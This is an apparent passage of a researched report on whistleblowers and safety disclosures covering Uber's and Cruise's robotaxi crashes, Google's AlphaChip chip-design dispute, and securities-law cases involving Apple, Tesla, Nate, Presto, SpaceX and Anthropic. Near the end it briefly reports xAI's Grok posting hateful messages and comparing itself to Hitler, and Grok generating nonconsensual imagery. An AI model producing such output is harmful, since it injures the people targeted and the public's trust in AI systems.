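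The crash did not test Miller's claim about training, because the operator had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The phone-rule figures do not settle his claim about dismissals either, since he was complaining about repeat offenders and the NTSB does not say whether any of the 18 were. The investigators found that supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras pointed at the operators, which was a more basic problem.

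The claim about staffing is the most impressive. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or discouraged the operator from watching television on duty.

Miller's email warned that the programme was damaging cars and supervising people badly. The published passages do not mention the suppressed braking or the software's trouble with people crossing mid-block, so reading them as a forecast of Herzberg's death would be hindsight bias.

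Five days was too short to retrain the operators, but Uber could have grounded the cars in a day, as it did on 19 March. When it resumed testing on 20 December, it put two people in each car and let any employee request a halt on safety grounds, both of which Miller had asked for in March. It also kept the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The Information had published his email ten days earlier, nearly nine months after he sent it. Uber told Corbett that an internal safety review had covered the email's contents, and that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road". Uber did not explain what the recipients had done between 13 and 18 March.

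### The anonymous letter about Cruise

Doubts about Cruise's timetable reached the press in 2018, when the company was aiming to launch in 2019. A person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology told The Information that self-driving cars would probably take a decade to come into wide use in major cities, a forecast that can't be judged until 2028. Cruise missed its 2019 target and began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021.

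Cruise needed a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for those rides. The commission's staff had published a proposal to grant one, which the commissioners could vote on from 2 June 2022 (CPUC, 2022). On 19 May, someone who claimed to be a long-serving Cruise employee wrote to the commission. The letter said that Cruise's cars regularly stalled in traffic, alone or in clusters, and that the company sometimes had to tow them because remote staff could not move them. According to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*, the writer also said that an internal safety report had gone unprocessed for at least six months. CBT News' *Anonymous whistleblower accuses GM-backed Cruise of chaotic safety culture* reports a further claim in the letter, that people working on critical safety systems could not see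 information about collisions.

The writer's broadest claim was that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" but are afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expect.

The commissioners approved the permit on 2 June. The public learned of the letter in mid-July, when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. The CPUC said it was looking into the concerns but did not tell Automotive News whether the commissioners had known of the letter when they voted. It also did not say whether it had checked that the writer worked at Cruise, which the writer had offered to help prove. The letter described specific events that the commission could have asked Cruise about in the two weeks before the vote, though a regulator can hardly halt a vote for every anonymous letter.

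Cruise replied that safety was its top priority and that 94% of about 2,000 employees had agreed in an internal survey, according to *Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022). An employee could agree and still think the launch was premature. And if staff were afraid to express doubts, as the letter claimed, the survey might have missed them.

The claim about stalled cars has been confirmed. Soon after the permit was granted, a group of Cruise cars blocked a San Francisco avenue, and the company acknowledged a technical problem. The claims about the unprocessed report, access to collision data and what most employees believed are unresolved.

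### The documents about children

In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal safety assessments at Cruise. Staff wrote these technical judgments as part of their work and did not necessarily want the cars off the road. According to the assessments, the cars had trouble recognising children in certain situations and detecting large holes in the road. After simulating one scenario, the assessors wrote that they "can't rule out" that a driverless car would have hit the child, as quoted in TheStreet's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that in one test a car detected a child-sized dummy and still drove into it at 28 mph. The Intercept also described a memo saying that Cruise had cut the number of driverless cars it ran in the daytime, when more children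 are about.

Cruise called the report a misrepresentation. It said its software "hadn't failed to detect children but merely failed to classify them as ...", and that its cars had beaten a human benchmark in tests of critical situations involving children (Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023)). Cruise thereby conceded the main technical point, since detecting a person does not ensure that a car responds safely. Uber's car had detected Herzberg before hitting her. Cruise put children in a special category because they behave less predictably than adults, so a car that did not recognise a child might not take the extra care.

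The evidence therefore bears out the claim that the software had trouble recognising children. It is still unclear whether Cruise's cars were more likely than human drivers to hit a child. Cruise said that the October 2023 crash was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, but that is too little driving to measure the risk to children. Regulators had little data of their own. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reports that when NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians that October, it described the total number of relevant incidents as "unknown".

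### What Cruise's staff knew on 3 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco junction against the light, and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. A CPUC judge ordered Cruise to hand over the report, and Cruise released it on 25 January 2024, less than four months after the crash (Cruise, 2024). It quotes internal messages at length, so outsiders could follow how the news spread inside the company almost minute by minute.

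A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and took more than 100 photos and videos, which were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in an emergency Slack channel with 77 employees. He had worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths after the impact. A colleague asked whether the woman had been under the car when it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so". The car's full video, which staff received at 6:28 a.m., showed he was right.

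More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. At 6:17, an engineer messaged Wood to make sure somebody would mention the movement, and Wood promised to do so. At 6:25, the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders about the movement, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Cruise gave its first briefing of the day at 9:05, to the San Francisco mayor's office.

Some of the Cruise employees who briefed officials knew about the dragging, although Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the colleagues sent to explain the crash had not been told. That report matches the account of the government affairs executive who briefed the mayor's office and said she was unaware of the dragging. But Wood was in the same meeting. He also played the video for NHTSA at 10:30, after a preparatory call in which Alicia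 Fenrick, Cruise's deputy general counsel, had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

### Why the regulators did not hear it

Cruise's staff had decided to show officials the full video and rely on it to convey what had happened. This plan depended on the video playing properly and on the officials noticing the dragging and asking about it. During the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise's team had prepared an answer about the car's second movement, but nobody asked about it and the team did not volunteer it. Afterwards someone marked that item in the notes "[Not discussed]".

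Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from the agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials also saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise's staff. But California's DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish conclusively which video the DMV had seen.

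A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of a crash. The form asks for "post-crash details", but the report Cruise filed did not mention the dragging. Fenrick, who knew about it, was one of the people responsible for approving the report. Before filing the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report, at GM's urging.

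Reporters first blamed Cruise's car for the whole crash, and executives were intent on proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first. At 6:45 a.m. they discussed correcting the company's statement to the press and decided not to. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, well after senior members of the team knew this was untrue. Forbes revealed the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

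Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that staff had set out to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators, and Cruise and GM were its clients. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's, so it is unclear how much GM knew before the 30-day report.

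At Uber, Miller's email reached people who could have grounded the cars, but they did not decide to do so. At Cruise, by contrast, the news spread widely, but nobody was specifically assigned to say aloud to a regulator that the car had dragged someone. Telling another hundred employees would not have changed that, because each could have assumed that a colleague would tell the regulator or that the video would show it.

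Cruise's executives received one warning much like Miller's. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people underneath them or just outside the area closest to the car. Vogt and the chief operating officer thought there was too little data to justify it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Cruise later recalled its cars to fix how they responded after a collision, which bore out the staff's concern about the software. It is unresolved whether grounding the cars that day would have prevented another injury.

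### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company then halted its robotaxi services across the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its staff. Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public, according to WardsAuto's *Cruise 'Misled' Frisco Robo-Taxi Accident Investigators*.

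Cruise's fines were comparatively small. In 2024 it agreed to settle with the CPUC for $112,500 and with NHTSA for $1.5 million. That November it also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides.

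## Google: a dispute over AI chip design

Nobody has a duty to check a company's research papers the way federal investigators and lawyers eventually examined what Uber's and Cruise's cars had done. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in the journal Nature that AI could lay out parts of a computer chip within hours and at least as well as human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager at Google, had been telling colleagues since 2020 that the company's own experiments did not support such claims. Google fired him in March 2022, and experts still disagree about who was right.

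### The task and the claim

A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of much smaller standard cells. Engineers usually place the macros first. If two macros that exchange data are far apart, the wires between them are longer, so signals arrive later and the chip uses more power. Placing macros too close together causes congestion, which means too many wires have to fit in the same space. Engineers can't try every possible arrangement because there are far too many.

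Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, who wrote the Nature paper, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the procedure. The software places the macros one at a time, a simpler program adds the standard cells, and the software receives a score for the whole layout. Working out how the finished chip would perform takes too long to do during training, so learning-based methods rely on quick estimates, as *DiversePlace* (2026) explains. Google's estimate is called the proxy cost, and lower is better. With the weights that outside testers later used, it is:

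proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The software can also practise on other chip designs before it attempts a new one, which is called pre-training.

According to the Nature paper, the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The paper also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, a technique from 1983. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some that make the layout worse, though fewer as it runs, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. Google later named its method AlphaChip.

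### The experiments inside Google

Most of the public information about the internal dispute comes from Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He signed it under penalty of perjury, and it quotes many emails, but he and his lawyers chose which to include.

Part of his team's job was to assess AlphaChip's commercial potential. In the summer of 2020 the team concluded that commercial placement tools were competitive with it. Google was then discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a company that sold one of those tools. On 1 September Chatterjee's manager, Anand Babu, told the lead researchers that AlphaChip was "not yet a universal win across blocks". Goldie replied that they had no evidence either way about designs other than Google's own AI chips, so it was safest to make no claim. She suggested saying that Google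 did not want to turn the method into a product, and letting the company infer that the method did not compare all that favourably. Chatterjee considered this misleading and wanted to tell the company explicitly how AlphaChip compared.

In October his team reported that simulated annealing "seems to reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. But a follow-up study in March 2021, meant to reconcile the two teams, found that the methods reached similar results on most blocks, though annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the AlphaChip team reproduced those results, so they are the best internal evidence on Chatterjee's side.

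Google had submitted the paper to Nature in November 2020. Chatterjee says he learned of it only when it was published, and he believes the journal's reviewers never saw his team's data. He says some colleagues were afraid to be associated with the criticism. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a research scientist, had taken his name off the annealing report at the request of a manager who had co-written the Nature paper. Yazdanbakhsh asked to have his name restored and to be protected from retaliation.

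Chatterjee, Yazdanbakhsh and others, including scientists outside Google, then wrote a paper called "Stronger Baselines". (A baseline is an existing method that a new one has to beat.) The paper reported that RePlAce achieved 26% better wirelength than Google's method with 100,000 times less computation. It also reported that Google's method, after 48 hours of pre-training and six more hours on the task, did not beat six hours of simulated annealing.

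### The refusal to publish and the dismissal

A Google committee refused to let Chatterjee and his colleagues publish. Its chair, Jon Orwant, said in a court declaration that the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote this declaration and say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the annealing results. They call the committee independent, but Chatterjee had objected that Orwant reported up to Dean, who was Google's head of research and a co-author of the Nature paper. The committee may have had good scientific reasons, but that reporting line made it hard to convince others of them.

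Chatterjee says he told managers that he would take the matter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* reports that the researchers hoped to do so before he was dismissed. Google said only that he was "terminated with cause", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Google had given him a written warning in April 2021 for making "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct. A Google investigator later declared that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud, which he denies.

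A draft of "Stronger Baselines" leaked soon after the dismissal. Chatterjee says he was not the source. The emails the researchers wrote in September 2020 became public with his amended complaint in February 2023.

In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out Chatterjee's lawsuit, Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported. There is no sign of a later ruling, settlement or trial. The California law Chatterjee relies on protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, so he could win even if AlphaChip works as well as Google says.

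### The outside tests

In 2023, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, reported a test in which human experts and simulated annealing outperformed Google's method. Goldie and her co-authors replied that the test had crippled AlphaChip by omitting pre-training, using half as many graphics processors as the Nature paper, and running 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512. They also said that the training stopped too early and that the test chips used older manufacturing technologies. In their own experiments, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. Their complaint about pre-training does not apply to "Stronger Baselines", which included it.

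The San Diego group then ran a larger test that dealt with most of these objections. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the result, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. This time the researchers used the pre-trained model that Google had released, 256 programs gathering experience and twice the recommended number of training rounds. They tested three processor designs in three technologies, including an academic 7-nanometre one closer to modern chips. They also put every layout through commercial design software to measure the final wiring, timing and power. The results for one design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in the oldest technology, were:

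| Method | Proxy cost | Wiring (metres) | Total delay beyond deadlines (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

Annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse was true of the human expert. Across 30 layouts of another design, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between proxy cost and final wiring, but less than 0.1 between proxy cost and timing. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the layouts identically.) Goldie and colleagues responded to a similar finding in the 2023 test by saying that machine-learning systems often train on targets only weakly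 related to the real goal. That is true, but it also makes a better proxy cost poor evidence of a better chip, whether AlphaChip or annealing produced the layout.

Annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost in six of the nine tests and on wiring in seven. The researchers counted six tests in which AlphaChip had better timing, but their results table shows only five. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on the two larger designs.

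The group also tested the one design that Google has made public, a processor called Ariane. The group's AlphaChip run reached a lower proxy cost than Google's published run, so the group was probably using the software properly. Annealing reached a slightly lower cost still. On a version of Ariane four times as large, AlphaChip learned only with pre-training, which supports Google's argument that pre-training matters. AlphaChip took 189 hours, while annealing found a slightly better layout in ten hours.

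*The False Dawn* (2023), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, goes further than the San Diego group, arguing that errors in the Nature paper substantially undermine its integrity. Markov published a later version in Communications of the ACM in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He concludes that AlphaChip lags behind human designers, annealing and commercial software, but he relies on "Stronger Baselines" and the 2023 test, so this is not a third independent result. Goldie and her co-authors say that he helped write "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They deny his suggestions of misconduct.

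### Google's chips and Nature's review

Google's best evidence is that it uses the method. Goldie and her co-authors count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive versions of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and seven in another processor. They argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar project to defend a research paper. This is persuasive evidence that the layouts are good, but it does not show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks.

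They also describe a May 2020 comparison on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. In June 2021 Chatterjee criticised what appears to be the same study. He wrote that AlphaChip's 13 first places came from eight different variants of the method, while the commercial tools ran on a couple of default settings. He added that about a third of one tool's runs had failed and that the team had counted them as losses without finding out why. Ranking the layouts blind would not correct for either problem.

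Nature began investigating the paper in 2023 and sent it through a second peer review. Goldie and her co-authors quote an editor who told them privately in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". That September the journal published an addendum and removed its warning note. The review cleared the paper, but other methods could still outperform the one it describes. The larger San Diego test also came out after the review ended.

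### Why outsiders could not settle it

The Nature paper's main results came from TPU blocks that Google has not released because they would reveal how its chips work. Google published code in January 2022 but supplied two key functions only in compiled form, and the San Diego group had to reverse-engineer them. Goldie and her co-authors maintain that the released code is enough to reproduce the method, and that another Google team replicated the results before the release. Cheng and colleagues reply that neither the code nor the data was fully available in November 2025, and that they knew of no successful published replication by outsiders. Both sides may be right, because the code could be enough to reproduce the method while the TPU experiments cannot be repeated without the unreleased blocks.

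Companies and researchers outside Google also kept information secret. Vendors' licences prevented Google from publishing comparisons with their tools, and the San Diego group had to disguise some figures to protect a chip manufacturer. Goldie and her co-authors say they asked the group more than ten times for files behind its 2023 results. The group has since published the code and data for its larger test.

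Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that public benchmarks exist so that everyone can keep their software private and still compare results on the same open designs. The magazine asked Google for AlphaChip's benchmark results, but Google did not provide them. Google's researchers had tested a version on an older public benchmark in 2021, but they consider open designs too dated to represent modern chips. An outside evaluator with access to Google's TPU blocks could run annealing and current commercial tools on them and publish only the scores.

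Researchers continue to build on AlphaChip's approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticises it for learning inefficiently.

### Which claims held up

| Claim by Chatterjee's team | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing reliably beats AlphaChip | Better proxy cost in six of nine public tests, but worse timing in most | Partly borne out |
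| RePlAce achieves 26% better wirelength with 100,000 times less computing | Shorter wiring in six of nine tests, by up to 25%; about 70,000 times less computing in one | Partly borne out |
| Commercial tools are competitive with AlphaChip | Cadence's tool had shorter wiring in all nine tests and better timing in six | Borne out |
| AlphaChip's results are not "superhuman" | Human experts usually did better on large public designs; the TPU results are unverified | Partly borne out |
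| Google's internal comparison was unfair to commercial tools | The records are not public | Unresolved |

The third claim received its grade partly because it was modest. It required only that the commercial tools be competitive, so it could still hold even if AlphaChip was better on TPU blocks, as Google's blind study suggests.

Weak baselines or an unfair comparison don't prove fraud, because researchers can choose them without meaning to deceive anyone. In November 2020, Eli Collins, a Google vice president, wrote that he saw no cheating, only researchers who are excited about early results and "perhaps hype them". He also defended Chatterjee as a sceptic with rational worries about overselling to a partner, but five months later Collins delivered a written warning to Chatterjee.

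## Apple and others: what investors were told about AI products

Satrajit Chatterjee worried that Google was overselling a chip-design tool to one business partner. A listed company that oversells an AI product may also mislead people who buy its shares, and American law lets them sue. But disclosure rules often allow companies to leave engineers' doubts out of what they tell investors.

### The disclosure rules

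A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That document and the company's later annual reports list its risks in a section called "risk factors". The SEC can demand changes to a filing but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

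Executives must not make false statements about important facts, or leave out facts whose absence makes their statements misleading. But they do not have to volunteer everything investors would like to know. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. An engineer's doubt therefore matters legally mainly when it conflicts with something an executive has said.

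Even then, the company may be entitled to leave it out. In Omnicare (2015), a case about opinions in a registration statement, the Supreme Court imagined a company that believed it was obeying the law, where six senior lawyers agreed and one junior lawyer had doubts. The court reasoned that omitting those doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. By the same logic, a company could probably state that it believes a product is safe without mentioning one unconvinced engineer. The omission would be much harder to defend if most of its safety team had objected.

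Companies also tend to write risk factors as possibilities. A manufacturer whose product already fails one time in five might warn that its products "may not perform as expected", which is true but omits the failure rate. Courts sometimes treat such wording as misleading. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although an internal memo had alerted executives to a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' main claims go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

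A 1995 law gives forecasts their own protection, known as a safe harbour. Shareholders cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. An executive who hears the engineers' doubts and sincerely disagrees is therefore fairly safe. The safe harbour does not cover statements of present fact, or anything a company says in connection with its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

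Judges also reject claims based on "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company might call its new assistant "amazing", promise to launch it by spring, and announce that it already answers 90% of questions correctly. An engineer whose tests show 60% has good evidence that the figure is false, but those tests would do little to challenge "amazing", which is puffery, or the launch date, which is a forecast.

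### Apple's personalised Siri

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could search a person's emails and messages and act inside other apps. An Apple employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the answer. Apple advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. It delayed them in March 2025, explaining that the work was taking "longer than we thought". It then withdrew the advertisements, as Tsai recounts in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026).

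Leaks followed almost immediately. Bloomberg reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and other executives had tried the features themselves shortly before the delay and found they did not work properly. A week later, it described a meeting at which Robby Walker, a senior director, told the Siri team that the features worked only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Walker called the delay "ugly" and said that showing the features to the public before they were ready had made it worse. In April 2025, ten months after the demonstration, The Information reported that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of some of the features before Apple presented them.

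In a Wall Street Journal interview that June, Federighi replied that Apple had filmed "real working software". Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said that releasing the features with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than delaying them.

These accounts may be compatible. Software can work well enough for a film, in which staff choose the question and can repeat a take, and still fail a fifth to a third of the time in ordinary use. Apple is also large and secretive, so one group could have had a working version that others on the Siri team had never seen. Joswiak's explanation supports the claim that the features were unreliable when Apple delayed them. Walker's percentages remain unconfirmed because Apple has not published its tests. The claim that team members had not seen the features working is also unconfirmed, and checking it would require Apple's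 records of which software was on whose test devices in June 2024.

Buyers of the iPhone 16 sued in March 2025 for false advertising and unfair competition. Apple agreed to pay $250 million in May 2026, and a judge preliminarily approved the settlement in July, according to MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026). Eligible owners could receive up to $95 per device, according to Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026), although Tsai thought that $25, a likelier sum, was not much consolation for a phone costing more than $800. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026) reports that a court document indicated in late August, when the iPhone 16 was almost two years old, when owners could probably start filing claims.

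Shareholders brought a separate lawsuit in June 2025, alleging that Apple had no functional prototype in June 2024 and could not reasonably have believed that the features would be ready for the iPhone 16. The consumer settlement does not resolve that case. Unlike buyers complaining that an advertised feature never arrived, shareholders alleging fraud must show that executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. The leaks give shareholders only limited help, because Bloomberg placed Federighi's doubts shortly before the delay, so they are not evidence that he disbelieved the demonstration nine months earlier.

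Apple's formal disclosures gave investors no earlier warning of the Siri delay. In its annual report of November 2024, Apple repeated its warning from previous years that it had to manage frequent introductions of new products successfully. On 1 May 2025, after Apple had announced the delay and Bloomberg and The Information had published their reports, chief executive Tim Cook told investors that Apple needed more time for the Siri features to meet its quality standards. The features were delayed again in February 2026, according to Tsai's blog. By then Apple had decided to base them on Google's Gemini models.

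### Tesla's forecasts and its annual reports

Tesla shareholders sued in February 2023, alleging that the company and Elon Musk had for four years overstated how well Autopilot and Full Self-Driving worked and how safe they were. They pointed to falls in the share price after bad news, including that month's recall of more than 362,000 cars.

A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the shareholders' complaint in 2024. Musk's predictions about when Tesla's cars would drive themselves counted as forward-looking statements, so the safe harbour protected them. The judge also held that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Tesla's other statements were false or that Musk knew they were.

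It is difficult to prove that someone knew their forecast was false, even with doubts on record like those Tesla's staff expressed to the California DMV in 2021. An engineer may think a forecast is far too optimistic while the person making it still believes it.

In its 2022 annual report, filed in January 2023, Tesla told investors that the Justice Department had requested documents about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It added that, to its knowledge, no agency had concluded that there was any wrongdoing. Reuters had reported a criminal investigation three months earlier. Investors could not tell from Tesla's statement what the documents contained or whether any engineer had objected to the company's claims. The DMV memo, which did contain a senior engineer's view, had by then been public for more than a year and a half.

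### People doing the work credited to AI

American fraud law also protects investors in private companies, although such companies publish no annual reports. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping start-up Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a civil case. Nate's app let users buy from any online shop with one tap. According to the prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases and that people stepped in only for unusual cases. They allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders.

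Some insiders knew this long before the charges. In June 2022 The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that workers had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions by hand during 2021. Nate denied the report, then ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted employees' access to internal automation figures, so many of Nate's staff may not have known how little the AI did. The charges are accusations, but the prosecutors had access to evidence from inside the company. Their account bears out the insiders' claim that people did most of the work, and supports the top of the range they gave. That claim reached the public almost three years before the charges, but too late for most of the investors, who had already paid.

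Presto Automation, which was listed on Nasdaq from 2022, sold Presto Voice, a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors about the system between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto did not disclose that, until September 2022, every unit it had installed ran on another company's speech recognition. It later installed its own version and claimed that this removed the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that most orders taken with that version still needed help from workers in the Philippines and India.

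Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. Nobody inside Presto is known to have objected, but the people who ran the service must have known how many orders needed help. The SEC found that Presto lacked adequate disclosure controls, the procedures for getting what staff know to the people who write the filings. Without adequate controls, that information can fail to reach investors even if nobody is trying to hide it.

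Both companies had misdescribed what their products were doing at the time, and neither the safe harbour nor the puffery defence protects such statements. Regulators could also count the orders that people had handled, while a shareholder who thinks Musk's timetable was dishonest has no comparable number to cite.

### What AI developers told investors in 2026

Until 2026, investors in most frontier labs were venture capital funds and large technology companies, which could ask questions in private. That year, two developers of frontier models filed to sell shares to the public, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok) in May and Anthropic in October. Both companies had good reason to warn about as many risks as possible, because the statutory safe harbour does not cover IPOs and buyers can sue over an error in a registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

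The risk factors in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) take up 38 pages and cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, SpaceX told investors that Grok had modes, including "Spicy" and "Unhinged", "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". Gizmodo found a warning that Grok's ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage the company's reputation. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX also disclosed that it already faced lawsuits and official investigations over such images, and it had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court.

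These warnings cover what users, advertisers and courts might do, but not what xAI's engineers thought of Grok. Less than three weeks after the filing, and days before SpaceX's shares began trading, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX. Kim, who left in September 2025, alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly objecting that it was neglecting safety, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's. He was especially worried that Grok could incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when that report came out. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a legal one.

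In July 2025, while Kim was still at xAI, Grok posted hateful messages and compared itself to Hitler. Kim argues in his complaint that this proved him right. xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions rather than the underlying model. Whichever was at fault, the posts confirm that Grok could produce hateful material, as Kim feared. But he predicted them only if he raised the concern before July, which the emails and messages in the case may establish. His concern about weapons is unresolved, and whether xAI fired him for speaking up is for the court to decide.

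Anthropic staff had voiced fears about AI before the company filed for its share offering. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. In response, Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers working on the two companies' share offerings would describe the possibility of AI killing everyone in a list of risk factors.

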